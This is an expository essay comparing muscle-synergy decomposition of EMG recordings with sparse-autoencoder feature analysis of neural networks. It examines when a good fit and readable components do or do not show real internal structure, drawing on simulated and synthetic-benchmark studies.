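# Features found in trained agents: real structure or artifacts of the analysis

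## Two ways of breaking activity into parts, and the claim each supports

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained neural networks. They often record the numbers a network computes at an intermediate stage, break them into simpler parts, and treat the parts as evidence of features, which are properties the network represents and uses. Since the late 1990s, motor neuroscientists, who study how nervous systems produce movement, have applied decompositions from the same mathematical family to muscle recordings. A handful of parts, called muscle synergies, can reproduce most of the activity of many muscles. Researchers still disagree about whether the nervous system builds movement from these synergies or whether they result from the limb, the task or the algorithm.

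"Component" is a neutral word for any unit that a decomposition returns, in either field. A component is an artifact if something other than the system's internal organisation produced it. Components found in trained agents could be artifacts too. A trained agent receives observations, chooses actions and collects reward. Its policy is the network that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy's weights so that the actions bring more reward. Researchers also use "agent" more loosely, for networks that learned to act by copying demonstrations.

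### Muscles in groups

Electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes on the skin or inside a muscle to record the electrical activity that accompanies contraction. Rectifying and smoothing the signal produces a curve for each muscle that rises as the muscle works harder and never falls below zero.

A limb has more muscles than most movements need, so many patterns of activation produce the same motion. Ting and Chvatal (2010), in *Decomposing Muscle Activity in Motor Tasks*, take up the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein's definition of coordination as "the process of mastering redundant degrees of freedom". Muscle synergies would simplify this process. A synergy is a fixed pattern of relative activation across several muscles, which the nervous system scales up or down as one unit. With five synergies for sixteen muscles, a controller has to set only five numbers at each moment instead of sixteen.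 Tresch and Jarc (2009), in *The case for and against muscle synergies*, give other reasons for the idea's appeal. A small set of useful groups narrows the search for a good command, and it could link a goal such as keeping one's balance to the muscles that serve it. The groups might also have evolved long ago and persisted in the spinal cord.

Experiments on frogs gave the idea its modern form. In 1999 Matthew Tresch, Philippe Saltiel and Emilio Bizzi cut the spinal cord off from the brain in seven frogs, clamped the hindlimb in place, scratched the skin at many sites and recorded nine leg muscles. Four synergies, mixed in varying proportions, accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in hundreds of responses per animal. When each response had to match a single pattern instead of a mixture, it took at least fifteen patterns to account for the same 90 per cent. Because the brain was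 disconnected, the spinal cord was the likely source of the grouping. *Muscle synergies in neuroscience and robotics* reviews the work that followed. Stimulation inside the frog's spinal cord produced similar groups, and in 2003 Andrea d'Avella, Saltiel and Bizzi described kicks in different directions with a few synergies that each unfold over time. Later recordings of jumping, swimming and walking contained some synergies common to several behaviours and others specific to one.

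Ten years after the first frog study, Tresch and Jarc judged much of the evidence for muscle synergies circumstantial. They took seriously two new studies of finger force in which moment-to-moment variability looked like the result of controlling muscles individually. *The neural origin of muscle synergies* (Bizzi and Cheung, 2013), by contrast, argued that synergies are physiological entities that the motor cortex and sensory signals combine.

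### From recordings to synergies

Suppose a researcher records $D$ muscles at $T$ moments and writes the readings into a matrix $M$, one row per muscle. The synergy model is

$$M \approx WC.$$

Each of the $N$ columns of $W$ is one synergy, a list of $D$ relative activation levels. Each row of $C$ gives the strength of one synergy over time. *Control of reaching movements by muscle synergy combinations* states the model at a single moment as $m(t) = \sum_i c_i(t)\,w_i$. All muscles in such a synergy switch on together. In the 2003 kicking study, each $w_i$ is instead a short sequence with delays between muscles, and the controller sets only its size and starting time.

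The equation alone does not determine the synergies. For any invertible matrix $R$, $(WR)(R^{-1}C)$ equals $WC$, so a different set of patterns with different strengths reproduces the data equally well. A method needs further constraints to pick one answer, and those constraints partly determine which synergies it finds.

Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the components to be at right angles to each other, ranks them by the variance each explains, and allows negative numbers in both matrices. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), the usual algorithm for EMG, minimises the squared error $\lVert M - WC\rVert^2$ while keeping every entry of $W$ and $C$ at zero or above, partly because muscle activity cannot be negative. This constraint also prevents components from cancelling each other, so they tend to look like parts that add up to a whole. The researcher chooses $N$ in advance,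 and the algorithm starts from random values and improves them step by step. The problem is convex only while one of the two matrices stays fixed. Over both together it is not convex, and different starts can end at different synergies, although Ting and Chvatal describe the search as convex, with no local minima.

Ting and Chvatal's simulation of two muscles shows how much the constraints matter. They built the data from two synergies, one with muscle 2 twice as active as muscle 1 and the other the reverse, each with a random strength between 0 and 1. PCA returned one component along the long axis of the data cloud, with 87 per cent of the variance, and a second at right angles to it, with 13 per cent. Neither resembled a true synergy, whereas both NMF components were close to the true ones. When Ting and Chvatal cut the range of the second synergy's strength to 0.3, the PCA components rotated,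 although the synergies were the same, and the NMF components barely moved. PCA still reproduced the data perfectly with the wrong components, because any two independent components can describe every point in a plane. NMF did well because the simulated data were non-negative sums of synergies, but in a living animal researchers would have to find out whether muscle activity is built that way.

The standard measure of fit is explained variance, the share of variation in the data that the components reproduce. EMG researchers call it "variance accounted for" (VAF) and usually compute it as

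$$\mathrm{VAF} = 1 - \frac{\sum (m - \hat m)^2}{\sum m^2},$$

where $\hat m$ is the reconstruction. The denominator measures distance from zero, whereas the ordinary statistical version measures distance from the mean. For a muscle that hovers around a level of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a flat line at 1 captures none of the changes and still scores 99 per cent. In Ting and Chvatal's recordings of one person keeping balance on a moving platform, with sixteen muscles and five components, NMF reached a VAF of 95.5 per cent and PCA 58.9. On squared correlation, which compares only the shapes of the curves, the two were almost level at 0.84 and 0.81.

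### Activations and superposition

A neural network passes its input through layers of units called neurons. For a given input, a layer's outputs, or activations, form a vector $h$ with one entry per neuron. Interpreting neurons one at a time works badly because many respond to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines it as a layer of dimension $n$ linearly representing many more than $n$ features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in a single number. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ each be 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, independently, and let the layer store $h = f_1 - f_2$. A readout that interprets $+1$ as the first feature and $-1$ as the second is wrong only when both are present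 and cancel to zero, which happens with probability $p^2$. It recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, about 99 per cent when $p$ is 0.01. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once, and on a nonlinear readout. Three features fit into two dimensions in the same way, along directions 120 degrees apart, but when all three are present at equal strength they sum to zero, as if none were present.

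Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. If two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features do not overlap.

To look for features in a real network, researchers assume a form for them. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has a direction $v_j$ in activation space and that the activations are approximately a weighted sum,

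$$h(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,v_j,$$

with $f_j(x)$ the strength of feature $j$ on input $x$. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, in which all features take this form, from a weak version, in which some do. The strong version has counterexamples: language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to test, because anyone can set a failed case aside as not one of the "some". Even a clear result depends on how the researcher describes the feature. In a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, linear readouts for black and white pieces reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, and readouts for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.

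### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active units out of a large set. Its units are latents. In the form that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses, an encoder computes the latents' strengths $z$ and a decoder rebuilds the activations:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

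The function $\sigma$ is typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. A common training objective is

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the strengths and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. The reconstruction term stops the encoder from inventing tidy labels that lose the original activation, and the sparsity term stops it from using many small strengths on every input, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. The same text warns against taking the result for "the" unique basis of features. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest strengths.

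SAEs are related to older methods such as PCA and NMF. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that an autoencoder with few latents works much like PCA, and that PCA gives the best reconstruction when the encoder and decoder are linear. An SAE instead has more latents than the layer has dimensions and limits how many are active at once. It keeps the strengths non-negative, as NMF does, but differs from NMF in allowing negative entries in the directions.

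Researchers already apply the method to networks that act. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) examines a robot-control model, which turns images and instructions into movements. The paper uses an SAE with 2,048 latents, at most 64 of them active at a time, to decompose the model's activations from 500 recorded attempts and look for latents associated with success or failure.

### The inference, and four places a component can come from

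Apart from a constant offset, the synergy model and the linear representation hypothesis use the same equation, which describes activity as a sum of fixed patterns with changing strengths. In both fields, when activity decomposes well into such patterns, researchers may infer that the controller works with them.

The inference would be valid under some assumptions. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) postulate that activations are exact sparse sums of feature directions and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that, if so, no other exact dictionary can describe every input with fewer features at a time, and any dictionary with fewer entries must use at least twice as many features on some input. These results depend entirely on the postulate. They concede that one could read so strong a conclusion as evidence against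 the postulate, since SAEs that differ only in their random starting values learn different latents.

Without the postulate, a component has four possible origins. One is internal organisation, which in a frog would be a set of spinal neurons driving several muscles together, and in a network would be a direction that one layer writes and later layers read. Another is the algorithm. PCA returns perpendicular components from any data, and an SAE with 2,048 latents returns up to 2,048 directions whether or not the network has that many features. This is why researchers also run SAEs on networks with random weights.

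The data or the task can also produce the pattern. If two features always occur together in the recordings, no analysis of those recordings can separate them, and they appear as one component. If an animal only walks while it is recorded, the analysis finds walking patterns. The body or the architecture may also impose the pattern. Jason Kutch and Francisco Valero-Cuevas used cadaver experiments and computer models to show that limb mechanics and task demands can couple muscles even when the controller drives each one independently. In a network, the architecture corresponds to the limb, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports that the architecture's geometry leaves depth-dependent signatures in SAE latents.

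Bodies and tasks limit which commands can succeed, and this limit alone can create structure in recorded activity. If a finger with three muscles must press with a set force in a set direction within a plane, its three activations have to satisfy two equations, one for each coordinate of the force. If the muscles' pulls add linearly, the solutions lie on a straight line. Every successful press by any controller falls on that line, so PCA on the recordings returns one component that explains all the variance. The controller's preferences affect only where along the line its commands fall. Niyo and Valero-Cuevas (2024), in *A Commentary on Latash*, call the set of workable commands the feasible activation set. They call a synergy "descriptive" if it merely reflects the shape of this set and "prescriptive" if the controller imposes the grouping. They argue that anyone who claims a synergy is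 prescriptive must show that the correlations follow from a control law or find the neurons that produce them. Similarly, an agent in a narrow corridor can only go forward or back, so its movements vary along one dimension regardless of how its policy works.

Interpretability has its own version of this distinction. Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation, where a readout can recover a feature from the activations, from its use, where later computation depends on it. Shi and colleagues set out six levels of claim:

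- the activations carry some information about the feature;
- a stated kind of decoder recovers it accurately;
- the analysis has found the feature's actual direction;
- the network behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces its activations;
- changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway;
- the account predicts the results of changes to which nobody fitted it.

Explained variance measures how closely $\hat h$ matches $h$, which is not direct evidence for any of these levels. In the two-muscle simulation, the match is perfect but the directions are wrong. Claiming that the controller is built from the components requires at least the fifth level.

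Defenders of either hypothesis can also explain away counterexamples. Tresch and Jarc complain that a defender of synergies can attribute any exception to other pathways that control single muscles. Similarly, a defender of the weak linear hypothesis can say that it doesn't cover a feature that turns out to be circular.

### Where the comparison is weak

EMG measures the nervous system's output, and very different nervous systems could send the same signals to the muscles. An agent's network activations come from inside the system, so a component found in them is at least a candidate for a step in the computation. The agent's actions are a closer match to EMG. *SAR* (2023) analyzed this kind of output. It trained policies to control simulated legs and hands, recorded the muscle activations, and extracted synergies with PCA followed by independent component analysis, a related method that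 looks for statistically independent sources. The simulated limbs have no spinal cord, so synergies found there cannot be evidence of spinal grouping.

The two methods also use different numbers of parts. Bizzi and Cheung cite estimates of four or five synergies for human walking and running, while Peng, Kleinberg and Garg train SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. Synergies compress the recording, and the surprising result is that so few are enough. SAEs usually expand it, so the comparable surprise would be that each input needs only a few latents. The difference narrows somewhat when more than one task is considered. Bizzi and Cheung accept that an animal's synergies may outnumber its muscles across everything it can do, and Tresch and Jarc consider a motor cortex that stores a great many muscle combinations and activates a few at a time, which is close to the assumption behind SAEs.

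The largest difference is that researchers can have much fuller access to a network than to an animal. *SAR* notes that researchers can record only a limited number of muscles in human legs and hands. Nobody can regrow a frog with scrambled spinal wiring and repeat the experiment. A network's owner can copy it, randomise its weights, delete a single latent's contribution and run the same input again. Much of the long argument over synergies exists because some experiments are difficult or impossible in animals. Most of these are feasible in networks, so there is less excuse for basing a feature claim on fit alone.

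## What a good fit and readable labels show

Before interpreting any synergies, researchers have to decide how many to extract. They usually run the factorisation with one synergy, then two, and so on, until the explained variance passes a cut-off. *Toward Robust and Reliable Muscle Synergy Analysis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports cut-offs from 80 to 95 per cent in the literature and no accepted standard. *When 90% of the variance is not enough* (Barradas, Kutch and colleagues, 2020) describes the common choice of 90 per cent as a heuristic.

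The number of synergies depends on the cut-off chosen. In one simulated elbow with 13 muscles, four synergies explain 94 per cent of the variance and five explain 98.5, so a 90 per cent cut-off gives four and a 95 per cent cut-off gives five. Some researchers instead plot explained variance against the number of synergies and look for the bend after which another synergy adds little. Others also check each muscle separately, because synergies can explain most of the total variance and still reproduce one muscle badly. Earlier steps also affect the count. Chen and colleagues report that different ways of scaling the muscles changed it by about one synergy, and that published counts for healthy walking range from two to six.

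Niyo and Valero-Cuevas call the components above the cut-off "coarse synergies" and the structure left in the remainder "fine synergies". Researchers often treat the remainder as noise without checking. Bartsch-Jimenez, Błażkiewicz and colleagues (2023) checked it in *"Fine synergies" describe motor adaptation in people with drop foot*, using recordings of eight leg muscles in ten people with drop foot, who have trouble lifting the front of the foot, and in 16 unimpaired people. Two NMF synergies explained about 92 per cent of the variance in the patients and 88 per cent in the controls. The patients walked very differently from the controls, yet only one muscle's weight in these synergies differed between the groups. The researchers then subtracted the two synergies and ran PCA on the remainder. Six muscles differed between the groups in the first component of the remainder, and four differed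 in the second.

The controls were 25 years old on average and the patients 53, the patients walked much more slowly, and the analysis used one stride per person. Drop foot may not have caused the differences, then. Still, random measurement noise would be unlikely to differ between the groups in so many muscles, so the cut-off probably removed something real.

Components on both sides of the cut-off are descriptive in Niyo and Valero-Cuevas's sense, and raising the cut-off does not make them prescriptive.

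### Two answers that fit perfectly

Even with NMF's ban on negative numbers, a perfect fit can leave the components undetermined. Suppose a nervous system drives three muscles through two synergies, $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$, with strengths $a$ and $b$. The muscle activity is then

$$a(1,1,0) + b(0,1,1) = (a,\; a+b,\; b).$$

Suppose also that in every recorded movement neither strength is more than twice the other. Now try a different pair of synergies, $(2,3,1)$ and $(1,3,2)$, with strengths $p$ and $q$. They give the same activity if $2p+q=a$ and $p+2q=b$, so

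$$p = \frac{2a-b}{3}, \qquad q = \frac{2b-a}{3}.$$

Both strengths are zero or above exactly when the ratio of $a$ to $b$ stays between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1. The second pair therefore fits the whole recording without error and without a single negative number. For the data point $(1,2,1)$, where $a=b=1$, the two accounts are

$$(1,1,0)+(0,1,1) \;=\; (1,2,1) \;=\; \tfrac13(2,3,1)+\tfrac13(1,3,2).$$

These accounts imply different wiring. In the true pair, neither synergy activates both muscle 1 and muscle 3, whereas both synergies in the other pair activate all three muscles. Both pairs give NMF a squared error of zero, as do many pairs in between. A single movement that used only the first true synergy, $(1,1,0)$, would rule out the other pair, because reproducing it would require a strength of $-\tfrac13$ for $(1,3,2)$, and NMF doesn't allow negative strengths. Since the fit is already perfect,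 the way to tell the pairs apart is to record a wider range of movements.

### Leaving muscles out

Surface electrodes can't reach every muscle, so most studies analyse a subset. Steele, Tresch and Perreault (2013), in *The number and choice of muscles impact the results of muscle synergy analyses*, tested how this affects the results, using a computer model of an arm with 30 muscles. The simulated hand pushed with ten newtons of force in each of 1,000 directions. For each direction, they computed the muscle activations with the smallest sum of squares that would produce the force. Four NMF synergies explained 88 per cent of the variance across all 30 muscles.

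They then repeated the analysis on random subsets of the muscles. With only five muscles, four synergies explained 98 per cent of the variance on average, as expected when there are almost as many synergies as muscles. But these synergies poorly matched the same muscles' weights in the full analysis. Their similarity averaged 0.57 on a scale where 0 is the similarity expected by chance and 1 is identity, and the average stayed below 0.8 for subsets of fewer than 11 muscles. Explained variance was therefore highest for the subsets whose synergies least resembled those of the whole arm.

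The choice of muscles mattered as well as the number. The best set of five reached 0.999, while a set of eight from an earlier experiment on people reached only 0.52. The shoulder's deltoid muscles dominated one synergy in the analysis of those eight, but none when all 30 muscles were included. Choosing the strongest muscles helped, and any set of more than seven chosen that way averaged above 0.9.

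Steele and colleagues built no synergies into the model, so the full-arm synergies in this comparison are a reference, not a ground truth. Yet when they analysed the same eight muscles as the human experiment, the model's synergies were about as similar to the volunteers' synergies as the volunteers' were to one another's. A good fit with recognisable groups can evidently arise without any grouping in the controller.

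### From muscle errors to missed targets

A small error in muscle activity can cause a large error in movement, especially where muscles pull against each other. If two opposing muscles of equal strength have activities of 0.6 and 0.4, the net pull is 0.2. A reconstruction of 0.55 and 0.45 has a VAF of 99 per cent, but its net pull is 0.1, half the correct value.

De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2013), in *Are muscle synergies useful for neural control?*, measured this effect at the wrist. Six men pushed against a fixed handle to move a cursor to 16 targets while electrodes recorded five muscles. The researchers had worked out a direction and strength of pull for each muscle. In the trials they analysed, the cursor moved according to the force calculated from these recordings, so they knew exactly how any change in muscle activity would move it. With the original activity, the cursor missed the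 targets by 3.6 per cent of the target distance on average. Four synergies reproduced that activity with a VAF of 95 per cent, but with them the cursor missed by 13.5 per cent. A single synergy still had a VAF of about 50 per cent, although it tensed all the muscles at once and did not move the cursor.

A better fit could even accompany lower accuracy. In a simulated elbow with 13 muscles, de Rugy and colleagues compared two selections of eight muscles. The selection with more overlap between muscles needed fewer synergies to explain over 90 per cent of the variance, but its aiming error never fell below 30 per cent, while the error for the other selection fell to 3.8 per cent.

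Berger and d'Avella (2014), in *Effective force control by muscle synergies*, replied with a similar task involving 13 arm and shoulder muscles. When the EMG drove the cursor, replacing it with four or five synergies made the reconstructed paths less accurate, as in the wrist study. But when measured hand force drove the cursor, the synergies predicted its path about as well as the individual muscles did. Part of the gap in the wrist study may therefore come from treating the EMG-based force as the true force. Six participants then steered the cursor in real time using only the synergies, and their errors in starting direction and end point did not differ significantly from those under ordinary force control.

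This is good evidence that a few synergies are enough for the task, though six people are too few to rule out a modest loss of accuracy. It isn't evidence that people normally use synergies, because a computer converted the muscle activity into synergies, and the participants' nervous systems could have produced that activity in any way.

### Loss recovered

Interpretability researchers have a measure that resembles aiming error more than explained variance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. To test an SAE, researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, run the rest of the network and measure the loss again. As a yardstick they also replace the activations with zeros. The loss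 recovered is

$$1 - \frac{L_{\mathrm{SAE}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}}{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}}.$$

A loss-recovered score of 1 means that the reconstruction did no damage, and 0 means that it did as much damage as replacing the layer's activations with zeros. As with VAF, zero is a generous baseline. *MetaSAEs* (2026) gives an example in which the original loss was 3.47 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and the reconstructions added 0.087. If replacing the activations with zeros had raised the loss to 10 nats, the loss recovered would be 98.7 per cent. Yet an extra 0.087 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 8 per cent. An average over ordinary text can also hide large damage to a rare behaviour.

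A high loss-recovered score is evidence that the reconstruction keeps most of the information later layers use. This supports the fourth of Shi and colleagues' levels, that the network behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. It is not evidence that the individual latents are real, because two dictionaries with identical reconstructions always have the same loss recovered. If the three muscles in the example above were neurons, the true and false pairs of directions would get the same score.

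### Components that people can name

Fit doesn't distinguish between such answers, so researchers often prefer the components that make sense to them. *The trade-off between maximizing reconstruction and physiological interpretation of muscle synergies with autoencoders* (Brambilla, Moscatelli and colleagues, 2025) shows that how much sense components make is only loosely related to how well they fit. The researchers recorded 16 muscles in 15 people who reached for targets all around them, and trained autoencoders with four or six hidden units and no sparsity penalty. They tried 16 combinations of mathematical functions in the encoder and decoder, two of which failed to train.

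With six synergies, the autoencoder with the best reconstruction had an $R^2$ of 0.85, slightly above NMF's 0.83. Its synergies had an average cosine similarity of only 0.54 with NMF's, where 1 means the same direction. Another autoencoder had an $R^2$ of 0.81 and a similarity of 0.88. Much of the difference came from the encoder, and encoders that allow negative strengths tended to find broad synergies that involve nearly every muscle. Brambilla and colleagues consider these less physiological, but they judge that by similarity to NMF synergies, and whether those are real is disputed. Their result is stronger evidence that models can fit almost equally well with very different components.

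SAEs have too many latents for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models to write and grade the labels. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure in SAEBench, a standard suite of tests. All passages are 21 tokens long. One language model describes each latent from 15 passages that activate it. A judge model uses this description to predict which of 14 new passages activate the latent. Four of these are chosen because they do, and the other ten are chosen at random. The score is the share of the 14 that the judge classifies correctly. Since most latents are rarely active, a judge that always answers "none" would score about 10 out of 14, or 71 per cent.

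In detection, the judge sees whole passages without any marks. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the judge decides whether the description fits those tokens. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe both methods in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They also describe simulation, an older method that takes more compute, in which a model predicts the latent's strength on every token. They found that latents from networks with random weights can score about as well as latents from trained ones. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses no descriptions. The judge sees five passages and has to pick out the one that doesn't activate the latent.

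The way researchers build a test can let a scorer do well without reading the descriptions. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results for 500 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAEs. The site cuts its 17-token examples around the point of strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91 per cent of the active examples. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the descriptions and 0.5 for guessing. The site does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software. When Chen instead placed the marks in the inactive examples at random, the rule still reached 0.880.

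The judges do not seem to have relied on this shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few examples where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also tested one judge on ordinary text cut at random points. Its predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it received the right descriptions and at 0.013 when it received shuffled ones. The descriptions therefore contain information about when latents are active, but a fuzzing score is hard to interpret without the score of the best rule that ignores the descriptions.

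### Absorption, hedging and the wrong sparsity level

A latent can have a sensible label, pass these tests and still be misleading, because the training objective rewards sparsity rather than truth. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) identified and named the best-studied case, feature absorption. It occurs when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S".

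Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short", and suppose that the network represents the word "short" as $s+t$. An SAE with one latent for each direction activates both at strength 1, for a total of 2. Another SAE could keep the first latent and point the second along $(s+t)/\sqrt2$. It then activates only the second, at strength $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second SAE has a smaller sparsity penalty, so training favours it, even though its "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short". *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives a simple score for this problem, which is called absorption. If the main latent responds to seven out of ten S-words and other latents cover the remaining three, the score is 30 per cent.

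Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One latent responded to most tokens that start with S but not to "short", which activated a latent specific to that word instead. Setting the specific latent to zero strongly reduced the model's tendency to give S as the first letter. After they removed the part of the specific latent that pointed along the "starts with S" direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect, so the specific latent had absorbed the general feature. They found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested.

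Automated scoring is poorly suited to finding cases that a latent misses. *SAEBench* (2025) describes a latent that responds to 95 per cent of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5 per cent. Every passage that strongly activates it contains an S-word, so "starts with S" looks like the right label. The test includes the missed words only if they happen to appear in its randomly chosen passages. A safety monitor that relied on a similar latent for deception would miss some cases of deception.

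Feature hedging comes from the reconstruction term instead, and affects SAEs with too few latents. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ of length 1, the second is present in half of the cases where the first is, and the SAE has a latent only for the first. If the latent points along $v_1$ and has strength 1 whenever the first feature is present, the average squared error in those cases is 0.5. If it points along $v_1 + 0.5v_2$, the error falls to 0.25. Training therefore mixes part of the second feature into the first one's latent, which improves the fit but makes the latent's direction less accurate.

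A wrongly set sparsity level also makes an SAE merge features, even when it has plenty of latents. If the SAE may use only one latent per input and an input contains two features, each at strength 1, a latent along either feature's true direction leaves a squared error of 1, while a latent along their sum leaves none. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists composite latents, which merge features that often occur together, among the side effects of sparsity.

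Chanin and colleagues found that in Gemma-2-2B SAEs with few active latents per input, the first-letter latents tended to be right when active but to miss many cases. In SAEs with many active latents, the first-letter latents caught more cases but also responded to wrong ones. The balance was best at roughly 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second, though it varied by letter. The latents did not match a simple linear readout trained to recognise first letters at any setting.

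## Tests on systems whose true structure is known

Nobody has a full list of the features in a model such as Gemma-2-2B, so researchers can't count how many of them an SAE has found. They can do this count with data they make themselves. They choose the feature directions, mix them into artificial activations, train an SAE on those activations and compare its latents with the chosen directions.

### Planting 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

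Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this test with 32 times as many features as dimensions, because SAEs for language models often have that many latents per dimension. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ of length 1 in a space of 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i.$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is a random strength, usually near 1. About 20 features were present at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, which matched the true numbers. For each feature, the researchers found the latent with the closest direction and checked whether their cosine similarity was above 0.8.

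The study compared four types of SAE, which limit the number of active latents in different ways. TopK keeps exactly the 20 strongest latents on every input. BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a whole batch of inputs, so one input can have 25 active latents and another 15. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and switches the latent off below it. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of latents, and each group has to reconstruct the activations without the latents outside it, which pushes common features into the smallest group.

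In one run, every feature was equally frequent. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features (BatchTopK matched three), while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. In another run, frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, which is closer to the long tail that researchers see in practice. All four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent.

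Wrong directions can fit this well because there are 3,200 of them in a space of only 100 dimensions. For any vector in that space, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it, enough to account for about 12 per cent of its squared length. An SAE can use about 20 latents on each input and adjust their directions during training, so it can explain most of the variance without matching any feature. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents for every input allows fewer such alternatives. BatchTopK differs from TopK in little else, which supports their explanation.

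The activations in this experiment were exact sparse sums of features, as Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's uniqueness proof requires, but a proof about the best dictionary doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

### Why frequent features come first

In the long-tailed run, the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. The training objective explains why. If an SAE ignores feature $i$, and overlaps between features are small, the average squared error rises by about

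$$p_i\,\mathbb{E}[c_i^2],$$

where $p_i$ is the feature's frequency. The strengths have the same distribution for all features, so only the frequency matters. Between the ends of the range it differs by a factor of about 20,000. Training therefore gains far more from a small improvement to a common feature's latent than from giving a rare feature a latent of its own.

Explained variance has the same bias. With these frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature occurrences. An SAE that finds only those and approximates the rest crudely can still get a respectable score. A feature tied to a rare behaviour would be among the features these SAEs were least likely to recover.

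### Correlated and nested features

The features in Korznikov and colleagues' test occur independently, which is unlikely in a real network. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are present at a time. Many of the features form trees. A feature like "golden retriever" can occur only when "dog" does, and features directly under the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird" under "animal", never occur together. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features.

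Each latent received an F1 score as a detector for the feature closest to it. The score is high only if the latent is usually right when active and also detects most occurrences of the feature. Matryoshka SAEs, the best type, reached about 0.88. Simple linear readouts trained with the correct answers reached 0.97 on the same activations, so the information was available in linear form, but the SAEs failed to separate it. Nonlinear features might explain poor SAE results on a language model, but they can't explain these results because the features here are linear by construction.

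The matching-pursuit SAE, one of the types in this test, chooses latents one at a time, picking whichever best fits what is left of the activation. It had the highest explained variance but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose and its recovery fell, because its extra flexibility let it fit the accidental overlaps between features.

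The two groups disagree about which SAE is best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on the *SynthSAEBench* data with 20 active latents, Matryoshka came last, with an average similarity of 0.31 between each true feature and its closest latent, and TopK came first with 0.64. They used their own training settings and a different score from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who pair latents and features one to one. In the rerun, SAEs with higher explained variance also tended to recover more, so explained variance was of some use for ranking them. But it was a poor guide to how much they had recovered, since BatchTopK with 100 active latents explained 89 per cent of the variance with an average similarity of 0.49.

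Synthetic data can also test the scores used to evaluate SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares an "oracle", whose latents are the true features with exactly the right strengths, with 35 SAEs trained on this benchmark and with controls that have random weights or shuffled directions. A score that ranks the oracle below an ordinary SAE, or does not rank the controls last, does not measure recovery of the true features.

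### Synergies planted in simulated recordings

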